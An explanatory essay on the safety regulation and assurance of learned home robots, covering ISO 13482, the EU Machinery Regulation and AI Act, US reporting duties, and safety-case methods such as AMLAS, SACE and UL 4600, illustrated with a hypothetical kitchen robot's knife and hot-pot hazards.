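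Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, discusses the revision of ISO 13482 in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety depends on the person and the robot together, because a home robot changes what people do, and their behaviour then changes what the robot senses and does next. Related guidance acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but in Lee's view ISO 13482 has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

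Suppose the kitchen robot's protective stop fails once in 1,000 times. In the first week, the older adult is wary of the robot and crosses its path twice a day. Later she learns that it always stops for her, and crosses its path 20 times a day without looking. The expected time between failures falls from

$$\frac{1{,}000}{2} = 500 \text{ days} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{1{,}000}{20} = 50 \text{ days}$$

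although nothing in the robot has changed. A laboratory test of the stop would give the same result in both cases. The robot's good behaviour has made the home more dangerous, and only a test that watches people over several weeks could reveal this.

Lee also asks whose movement engineers will treat as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says the groups that write the standard don't systematically include them. ISO's 2024 draft partly addresses this in a footnote, which requires designers who use ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 m/s walking speed, to consider whether its figures suit older people and children. If they don't, the designer has to find better ones.

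The revision does have some tests. The contents of ISO's draft include a section on verification for most hazards, including "autonomous decisions and actions", and an annex with an example test for braking distance. But braking on a clear floor is much easier to test than changes in a family's habits. Lee's complaint about enforcement is weaker, because standards committees have no power to fine anyone or take a robot off the market, which is the job of governments.

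A committee could turn part of Lee's argument into a test. It could require makers to place robots with a varied group of families for a month and compare how close people come to the moving robot in the first and last weeks. The maker would have to show that the protections are still good enough for the later behaviour. The committee would still have to choose which families to include, and Lee is right that engineering alone can't settle that choice.

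### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but for a short list of products they need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two entries on that list concern machine learning:

- Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function.
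- Machines with a system of this kind built in, though the outside assessment then covers only that system.

Whether the kitchen robot needs an outside assessor therefore depends on what its maker relies on for protection.

| Protection in the maker's risk assessment | Outside assessment |
|---|---|
| A laser scanner and a relay stop the robot near people | Not required under these entries, as nothing in the protection is learned |
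| A neural network detects people and triggers the stop | Required for that network, if it counts as self-evolving |
| The learned policy keeps knives out of the toddler's reach | Required for the policy, if it counts as self-evolving |

In the first two designs, nobody outside the company has to check where the policy puts knives. The Regulation ties a safety function to a protective measure, so a maker might avoid outside assessment by describing the policy as only a way of doing chores. The maker would then have to control the knife hazard another way, such as by having an adult put the knives away. If there is no other protective measure, the policy is the protective measure, even if the maker describes it differently.

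The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that trained models count even if they stop learning before sale, because what they learned in training makes their behaviour unpredictable in use. Under this reading, which Intertek has an interest in because it earns money from assessments, most machine-learning components would face the stricter rules. But the clause on risk assessment, quoted by IBF Solutions, refers to hazards that might arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests a machine that changes after sale. A maker whose network stops learning before sale should still settle the question early with a notified body, since being wrong could keep the robot off the market.

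Under the Regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy also must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is hard to combine with a robot that does whatever a family asks. The maker could define the task as clearing tables and have the robot refuse everything else, or define it as housework and assess far more situations. The narrow definition is safer and easier to defend, but many buyers would want a robot that can do more.

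These machines must also record data about the safety-related decisions of their software and keep it for a year. Makers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Both records can help establish which version was running when someone was hurt, but the Regulation requires them so that authorities can ask for proof of compliance. These clauses don't give the family of an injured child a right to see the records.

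The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with Wi-Fi might count as one. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots has an annex that relates it to the Regulation, so ISO evidently expects at least some of these robots to count as machinery. A maker has to establish at the start which law applies, because a different law would mean a different assessment.

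The change of law also affects standards. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the new ISO 10218 in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, nearly 19 months after the standard was published. But the listing is under the old directive, and the same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, 135 days after the listing. Companies can still use the standard after that, but the legal presumption will continue only if the standard is listed under the Regulation.

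### How the AI Act applies after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally set its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines, so a maker might have had to satisfy two overlapping laws. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly.

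The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will come back through the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), obliges the Commission to add rules there that reflect these requirements, including quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, which could leave a gap of about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

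During the gap, the Regulation's general safety requirements still apply. Makers may also use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no AI standards are available yet under the Regulation, and that the reform's effect will depend on what the Commission puts in the additional rules. EUROGIP expects makers to need one assessment instead of two, which is a real saving if the single assessment is as thorough as the two it replaces.

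The kitchen robot's policy might not fall in the high-risk class. An AI system in a machine is in that class only if it is a safety component or a regulated product in its own right. The product must also need outside assessment.

The Omnibus makes the safety-component condition fairly easy to meet. AI used only for convenience or automation doesn't count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, even if its purpose is convenience. A policy that moves a 60 kg robot around a kitchen clearly meets the condition. Some companies will probably argue that it doesn't, because a recital, which explains the law but doesn't override its articles, gives more weight to the purpose the maker declares.

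The outside-assessment condition is harder to meet because it depends on the Machinery Regulation's list. If the protective stop uses an ordinary laser scanner and the maker doesn't rely on the policy for protection, the robot may need no outside assessment, in which case its policy isn't high-risk either. This gives makers a reason to use independent protections, which is sensible for collisions but much less so for semantic hazards, which no laser scanner can prevent.

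The Omnibus also lets each EU country decide whether to allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before sale. The maker and a national authority must agree on a test plan. In a country that allows such tests, a maker could try the kitchen robot in a few homes under supervision, which would suit a staged release.

### Who has to report an injury

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is one of the rules that will not apply to machinery until the Commission adds them to the Machinery Regulation. Even then, it will probably cover only AI classed as high-risk. If a kitchen robot outside that class knocked over a toddler, the duty would not apply, although other product safety laws may still require a report.

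In the United States, who must report a robot accident depends on where it happens. Employers under federal OSHA must report a worker's death within eight hours and a severe injury within 24 hours. For robots in homes, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers and sellers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

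The rule for consumer products gives a robot maker a reason to check its logs, though a careless maker may see a reason to avoid them. The rule is also hard to apply to a learned policy. If the kitchen robot knocks the toddler over once in 3,000 clearings, every motor and sensor may be working and the software may be what the maker intended to install. The company could call this normal variation, while an investigator could argue that a product that predictably injures children is defective however it was made. The investigator's reading seems better because the law is meant to prevent injuries.

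### The American approach to robots at work and at home

The United States relies more on general duties than on rules written for robots that use machine learning. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This duty covers hazards from any type of machine, including humanoid robots and welding arms.

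Consensus standards help show which hazards an industry recognises. The American version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, and The Robot Report said in February 2025 that a new edition based on the revised ISO text should appear later that year. Following it is normally voluntary, but an employer who ignored it would struggle to claim after an accident that nobody knew about the danger. This reasoning is weaker for semantic hazards. If a warehouse robot puts a leaking bottle of acid on a high shelf because someone told it to clear the floor, the employer could argue that no standard had mentioned such a mistake.

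American law has no general approval process for household goods, so the kitchen robot could be sold without the CPSC's approval. The agency can seek a recall later, as it did with the LawnBott mowers. Useful products reach people quickly this way, but a fault may not be discovered until a child is injured. With 10,000 robots already sold, a recall also depends on reaching every household, unless the maker can switch off the dangerous function remotely.

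### Do standards come too late to help?

The dates support the view that standards lag too far behind the technology. ISO replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 after 14 years, and spent nearly eight of them on the revision. The first edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, before vision-language-action models existed. 1X took orders for more than 10,000 home robots in October 2025. The standard for balancing robots is expected over two and a half years after that, and it won't cover homes.

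European law already requires makers to assess every foreseeable risk, whether or not a standard mentions it. A toddler picking up a knife from a low counter is easy to foresee, so a maker of machinery must include it in the risk assessment even though ISO 13482 has no test for it. The same duty covers a robot that restarts when someone pulls a tablecloth free. General duties also apply to new technology immediately, whereas a detailed standard for the robots of 2026 might be out of date by the time ISO published it.

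There is no agreed amount of evidence for showing that a general duty has been met. Suppose one company stages 3,000 encounters between its robot and a child-sized dummy, another stages 30, and neither records a failure. By the rule of three, the larger test rules out failure rates above about 0.1%, while the smaller one rules out only those above about 10%. Both companies can truthfully write that they tested the hazard and found no problem. An inspector may think 30 tests are far too few but has no published minimum to cite.

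The delay is a stronger objection to selling learned robots for homes than to using them in fenced factory cells. In a factory, ISO 10218 already provides levels for stops and speed limits, and the employer can put up a fence, train the staff and carry out a second assessment on site. A family has to rely on the maker's own assessment, possibly with no outside check of the learned policy.

Waiting for a complete standard would also have drawbacks, since an older adult who can't lift a hot pot safely might be better off with an imperfect robot. A committee could work faster by agreeing on a few tests for the worst foreseeable hazards, such as knives within a child's reach or a robot restarting while someone's hand is near its gripper, and leaving the choice of technology to the maker. Those tests would miss many hazards, but they would let a parent compare two robots, and a company that had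 staged only 30 encounters would have to explain why it had staged so few.

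## What should a safety case for a learned robot contain?

A safety case is the document in which a company explains why its tests and protections are enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for the kitchen robot in homes without children therefore doesn't cover the same robot in a home with a toddler.

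According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit a safety case for approval, and standards for road vehicles and railway electronics also recommend safety cases.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the base stops before it reaches a child". Evidence is the test report, calculation or failure record that supports the claim. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. If the maker stages 3,000 emergencies with a child-sized dummy and the stop works every time, the argument has to explain why the dummy is a fair substitute for a child and why the laboratory floor is like a customer's. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without proof, such as "nobody covers the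 distance sensor".

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. Strategies, which explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, go in parallelograms, and evidence goes in circles at the bottom. Rounded boxes give the context, such as the operating conditions, and ovals hold the assumptions. A rectangle with nothing under it is a claim without support, which is easier to notice in a diagram than in a 200-page document. But a circle marked "test report" looks the same whether the maker ran 30 tests or 3,000, so a reviewer still has to read the report.

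### AMLAS: the learned component

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. It has six stages, shown here with invented examples for a model that detects whether the kitchen robot is holding something sharp.

| Stage | What the maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decides which of the robot's safety requirements the model has to meet | The robot must know when it is holding a blade |
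| Requirements | Turns them into something measurable | The model misses at most one blade in 6,000 |
| Data | Collects suitable examples and checks them | Peelers, steak knives and broken glass, some in steam |
| Learning | Trains the model and justifies the choices made | Why a small, fast model is good enough |
| Verification | Checks the model against the requirements | Kitchens and knives that the developers never used |
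| Deployment | Installs the model in the robot and tests it there | The same test with the robot's own cameras |

The second stage turns a vague requirement into one that can be tested. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 m from a crossing. This becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

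In the data stage, even a large data set can lack runs under critical combinations of conditions. Yang and colleagues imagine a hospital robot with 100,000 recorded runs through empty corridors in daytime. These runs don't show how the robot behaves at night on a wet floor in a crowded corridor with a wheelchair user. Yang and colleagues would set a minimum number of independent runs for every critical combination and hold back the data set until each minimum is met.

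Applying AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system for cars, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence for one learned component.

The method fits some parts of a robot better than others. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, particularly models that sort things into classes, as a blade detector does. The kitchen robot's policy also learns from recordings before release, but it outputs movements. Each movement is much harder to mark right or wrong, because there are many acceptable ways to carry a plate.

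AMLAS also assumes that its initial safety requirements are correct, so the safety case for the whole system must justify them. If nobody had written a requirement to keep knives out of a toddler's reach, the maker could complete all 17 AMLAS activities and still sell a robot that leaves knives on a low counter.

### SACE and UL 4600: the whole robot

The companion method, SACE, covers the whole machine and its surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It then divides this into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context.

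The second half is unusual and suits a home robot well. The kitchen robot leaves its operating context whenever someone asks it to carry a lit birthday cake into the garden. Under SACE, a takeover by a remote operator also counts as leaving that context. The maker has to show that the robot recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and can keep risk low while outside it.

For the first half, the maker describes the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios and writes a "safe operating concept", a specification of how the robot must behave to avoid them. Requirements, design, possible failures and verification follow from that. Because the circles on the diagram look identical, SACE also uses black squares, called assurance claim points, to mark where the maker must argue separately for confidence in something, such as the completeness of the hazard list.

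SACE has three large gaps by design. It assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It stops at release, so it doesn't cover managing safety in use. It also covers only one robot at a time, not several working together.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products written mainly with self-driving vehicles in mind, helps with the second gap. It requires a safety case that covers the product's whole life and addresses long lists of topics and pitfalls. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in use to check whether the case's claims are still true. For the kitchen robot, one indicator could be the number of sharp objects that families find outside the knife box. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment as well, but it sets no pass mark for safety, so two makers could follow it with very different targets.

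All three documents are harder to apply to a robot that takes open-ended requests. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn that general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of assurance methods that depend on a specific context. The kitchen robot's maker can reduce this problem by having the robot refuse most requests, but this makes the product less useful.

### One branch: hot and sharp objects

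No evidence could show that the kitchen robot will never injure a child by handling hot or sharp objects, so the maker has to claim a maximum rate instead. If the target for all injuries is one per million hours, this branch of the safety case might get a tenth of that. The claim would then be that, in homes within the operating conditions, the robot injures a child this way less than once in 10 million hours.

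Counting injuries can't prove this before sale. Under the 3/*T* rule, it would take 30 million hours without an injury, and 10,000 robots each running 300 hours a year would need ten years to reach that total. The maker therefore has to divide the claim into parts that it can test sooner.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that exists in late 2026 | Evidence that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper doesn't release a hot pot until it is over a heatproof mat | Failure data for ordinary heat sensors and interlocks | Tests with many kinds of pot and handle |
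| The arm doesn't touch a child with something hot or sharp | Tests of safety filters, mostly in simulation or on research arms | Tests on this robot with a child-sized dummy |
| The robot knows when it is holding a blade | Benchmarks of hazard recognition | Miss rate with its own cameras, in steam and with the blade half hidden |
| It puts blades only where no toddler can reach | Benchmarks of written or simulated plans | Placement errors in real kitchens |
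| It stops and asks when a situation is unfamiliar | Early research | A measured rate of failing to ask |

Kim and colleagues distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. By that classification, only the interlock has good statistical support, and most of the rest is empirical, meaning that it worked in the trials conducted. They also say that methods that intervene when a robot is uncertain are immature, which is why the last row contains so little.

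The existing evidence also has to match the claim. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a filter for learned policies in two simulated benchmarks. Its collision measure flags any disturbance of the hazardous object, even if the robot never touches it. With moving hazards, 82% of flagged runs involved contact without the filter, compared with 48% with it. For a claim about touching a child, the maker should cite contacts rather than all flagged runs, although a simulated object is a poor substitute for a child.

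Benchmarks of hazard recognition have a similar limit. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *EmbodiSafety*, with 1,092 single-moment tasks and 540 longer ones, because they think judgements of safe or unsafe don't adequately test whether a model understands a hazard. A good score would be encouraging, but it wouldn't give the miss rate for peelers in a steamy kitchen. In *EMBGuard* (2026), a model built to guard robots against hazards scored only 23.4% for hazard accuracy. Its recall for safe cases was 61.5%, so it flagged more than a third of them as dangerous. At that rate, a robot clearing 20 harmless items would raise about eight false alarms, and most families would switch the guard off.

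The half of the branch about hot objects looks achievable, because a heat sensor and a gripper lock can work without the policy. A reviewer should still ask about a pot with a cool plastic handle, since a sensor in the gripper would measure the temperature of the handle instead of the pot. The maker would need an infrared sensor pointed at the pot.

The sharp half is much harder. Assume the robot meets one knife a day and that one misplaced knife in 20 injures a child. To stay within the target, it may misplace a knife only once in 500,000 hours, during which it handles

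$$500{,}000 \times \frac{365}{300} \approx 600{,}000$$

knives. Showing an error rate of one in 600,000 would take about 1.8 million test placements without a mistake.

If an adult puts the knives away first and forgets only one in 100, the robot handles far fewer knives and can be allowed to misplace one in 6,000 of them. Showing that it meets this limit takes 18,000 placements without an error, which ten robots doing one every two minutes could finish in 60 hours each. The claim then also depends on the adult, so the maker has to measure how often families forget a knife. It also has to test with knives under napkins, because a forgotten knife is probably there and the detector is most likely to miss it there.

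### The hazard log row for a knife

Each branch relies on a hazard log, a table with a row for every serious hazard. Engineers keep the log up to date for as long as the product is in use. The fields below mostly follow a list from Yang and colleagues. The scenario comes from the STPA of the kitchen robot, and the other entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Someone says "clear the table". An adult has missed a steak knife, the robot puts it on the low counter, and the toddler picks it up later |
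| Severity | Deep cut or loss of an eye |
| Preventive control | An adult puts knives away first; the robot may release a blade only into a lidded box on a high rack |
| Detector | A separate model checks every gripped object for a blade |
| Safe state | Base still, gripper closed, blade held over the middle of the table; the robot calls an adult |
| Test | 18,000 placements with no blade outside the box, including hidden blades and fogged cameras |
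| Evidence | None yet, so the robot may not be sold for homes with toddlers |
| Owner | Head of product safety, who can stop sales |
| Reopened by | A new policy, detector, camera, gripper or rack; a new group of users; any blade found outside the box |

An emergency stop at the wrong moment could leave the blade at the height of the toddler's face, so the robot should carry a knife only along a path where it can quickly reach a safe state, in this case the middle of the table. The safety case should include a test that it can do so.

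The owner needs the authority to make decisions. If the head of product safety can only advise, the log should instead name whoever can overrule that person as the owner.

### Counting the hazards that rest on the policy

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a simple summary of such a log. It is the share of critical hazards with a barrier that works without the learned policy:

$$C = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_N}{N}$$

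*C* is the coverage, *N* is the number of hazards rated intolerable in the risk assessment, and each *b* is 1 if that hazard has such a barrier and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting *C* from 1 gives the share of these hazards whose control still depends on the policy.

Suppose the kitchen robot has five critical hazards:

| Critical hazard | Barrier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into a child | Monitored speed limit and protective stop | 1 |
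| Pressing a child against a cabinet | Weak motors | 1 |
| Releasing a hot pot in the wrong place | Heat sensor and gripper lock | 1 |
| Leaving a knife within reach | None | 0 |
| Handing someone bleach instead of water | None | 0 |

The coverage is 3/5, or 60%, so the other two critical hazards depend on the policy. An update to the policy could invalidate the evidence for those two, so listing them by name is probably more useful than giving the percentage.

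Yang and colleagues say that the figure doesn't measure the remaining risk and isn't a threshold for certification. The maker can also raise it without changing the robot. Splitting "pressing a child against a cabinet" into separate rows for the head, chest and hand brings coverage to 5/7, or 71%. Adding the blade detector could raise the original figure to 80%, because the definition accepts an independently evaluated filter. But a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and steam can fog the detector's camera as easily as the policy's.

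### BIG and the patterns for instructed vehicles

A safety case can meet every injury target and still leave out things that matter to a family, such as who watches the robot's recordings. The balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument is meant to cover these too. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a whole-system approach. It combines AMLAS and SACE with PRAISE, a method for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable (University of York, *The BIG Argument*). For the kitchen robot, the ethical part might address whether it is fair that the parents get the convenience while the toddler bears much of the risk.

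*Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (Hawkins and McDermid, 2026) applies BIG to factories, with examples that include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoids. The Global Initiative for Industrial Safety (GIFIS) and Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy released the briefing paper on 28 May. The examples can show that engineers are able to organise a safety case this way, but not that robots with such a case injure fewer people. The announcement of the paper mentions no comparison with other methods.

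*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a second proposal, RAISE, a method for cars that run a vision-language-action model and take spoken requests from passengers. It contains two reusable arguments, one to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to support the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Each argument breaks its claim down by situation, such as changing lanes, reversing or waiting at an intersection, because an instruction to reverse may be fine in an empty street but could kill a pedestrian behind the car.

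The researchers looked for those situations by adding "safe events" to an ordinary car hazard analysis. These events describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. A kitchen robot that refuses to move out of a doorway when the older adult asks it to is also dangerous, so its safety case needs a claim that it obeys safe instructions as well as a claim that it refuses unsafe ones.

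Yu and colleagues evaluated RAISE on a small scale, building a partial safety case for one driving model, SimLingo, in the CARLA simulator. They did not measure how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, compare RAISE with another method, or have outside assessors review the result. The case's top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only in a simulator where vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. They leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to later work, and ambiguous requests are common in a home. The patterns are useful for outlining a kitchen robot's safety case, but they don't provide any of the evidence it would need.

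### Why a safety case can mislead

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases. Someone whose job is to show that a robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. RAISE is open to this bias because, for each claim at the bottom of the diagram, it searches the system's own documents for support and has no explicit step for finding evidence against the claim.

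A good remedy is to write the doubts into the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. The cool plastic handle is one example, and a toddler climbing on a chair to reach the high rack is another. Each defeater stays in the document until someone answers it with evidence, and the failed tests stay there too. A parent or care worker should also get a chance to challenge the argument.

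The way a maker counts interventions can also bias its estimate of the failure rate. Yang and colleagues describe 500 test runs with no known accident, in which a person or backup controller intervened 12 times. A maker that counts those 12 as safe can report an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. If it counts all 12 as failures, the upper bound is 3.9%. The safety case should give both bounds, because nobody knows how those 12 would have ended without the intervention.

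Another complaint is that a maker can complete the paperwork without making the robot any safer. A careful company and a careless one would produce much the same 34 AMLAS documents. The best defence is to set a numerical limit for each claim before testing starts, and to state what will happen if the robot misses it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a warehouse robot may go ahead only if the upper bound on its rate of unsafe actions is below 1%. Model A completes 94% of its tasks and makes 12 unsafe moves in 1,000 trials. Model B completes 91% and makes two. Model A's upper bound is 1.91% and Model B's is 0.60%, so Model A fails even though it completes more tasks. If the company had chosen the limit after seeing these results, it might have chosen 2%, which would have let Model A pass.

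Someone outside the project needs to be able to enforce these stop conditions. Critics also say that safety cases depend on the regulatory culture around them. A regulator can refuse to approve an infusion pump, but an American maker of home robots can start selling without showing its safety case to anyone.

Confidence is harder to fix. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only

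$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

or 60% sure of them all. A diagram with ten well-supported boxes gives no hint of this. Statistical bounds help where there are test counts, and assurance claim points at least show where the doubt is. But nobody can calculate a reliable probability that the hazard list is complete. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, conclude that extensions to conventional methods, used together, "may go some way" towards closing such gaps. That seems a fair summary of the reply to this objection, which is only a partial one.

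The people who write the safety case usually work for the company that wants to sell the robot, so they have a financial conflict of interest. This can lead to disputes like the Figure AI lawsuit, in which a former safety head alleges that the company gutted his safety plan. An independent reviewer should check the case, but a reviewer whom the maker pays also has a reason to keep the client happy. UL recommends independent assurance for robots that leave controlled factory zones, and it sells that service. A regulator or insurer could choose the reviewer instead, and the fee should be the same whatever the verdict. The reviewer also needs access to the failed tests and the right to publish a short summary that the maker can't edit.

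Even with these replies, a safety case does not prove that a robot is safe. It is useful mainly because outsiders can find its weakest claim and ask about it, which they cannot do if the maker publishes only a success rate.

### What should reopen the case

A safety case describes one version of the robot at one time. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a case for AI needs continual updating, because developers discover what a model can do after training it, and because fine-tuning and use change its risks. For the kitchen robot, "version" should cover the policy, detector, firmware, calibration and operating conditions together. Any change to these that affects safety creates a new version to assess.

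Small changes to a robot can affect its safety. In a hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, a camera update leaves a robot's success rate at 96%, but its slowest reactions lengthen from 72 to 128 milliseconds, over the limit of 100. A maker that tracked only the success rate would miss this. Yang and colleagues would stop the rollout, restrict the robot's movement and restore the last approved version.

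They recommend releasing an update in four steps:

1. Run the new version in the background, where it receives real data but can't move the robot.
2. Install it on a few robots, or allow it only in restricted conditions.
3. Compare it with the old version in every situation on the test list, including unsafe actions, delays and human interventions.
4. Extend it to the rest of the fleet or withdraw it, by rules written in advance.

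The first step is safe, but because the policy only runs in the background, the maker can't observe how the toddler would have reacted to its movements. The maker should also repeat the 18,000 placements for the knife row before the second step, because that row depends on learned models.

The evidence in a safety case can become outdated even if nobody updates the robot, because its parts wear. Yang and colleagues calculate that a robot needs 1.90 m of clear space around people when it is new, but 2.86 m once its brakes are worn, its reaction is 60 milliseconds slower and its sensors are less certain. A worn robot that keeps people 2 m away would still pass a check against the original figure, but it would be 0.86 m too close. The kitchen robot should therefore measure its braking distance regularly and slow down if that distance increases.

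Reports from families should reopen the case even when the reported rate is within the claimed limit. Suppose the case for a later version claims fewer than one misplaced knife in 1,000, and 10,000 robots put away one knife a day each. In one week, families report 25 knives outside the box, or one in 2,800. That rate is within the claim, but if families notice or report only one misplaced knife in five, the true rate is one in 560 and the claim is false.

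The owner of the knife row should have every robot leave cutlery alone from that day, before that question is settled. The investigation can then establish which part of the case was wrong. If the detector missed the knives, the test evidence was too weak. If it recognised them and the lid of the box jammed, the evidence for the detector still holds, but the argument left out the lid. If toddlers were opening the box, the assumption about what they can reach was false. Each answer leads to a different repair, and the new scenario goes on the test list for every later version.

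After an injury, the maker should also suspend the function involved across the fleet and send the reopened case to the independent reviewer, who would have to agree before the function returns. This will sometimes take a useful function away from thousands of families because of an accident that turns out to have had nothing to do with the robot. That is acceptable for a function that puts knives near toddlers, since families would only have to clear the table by hand for a few weeks.
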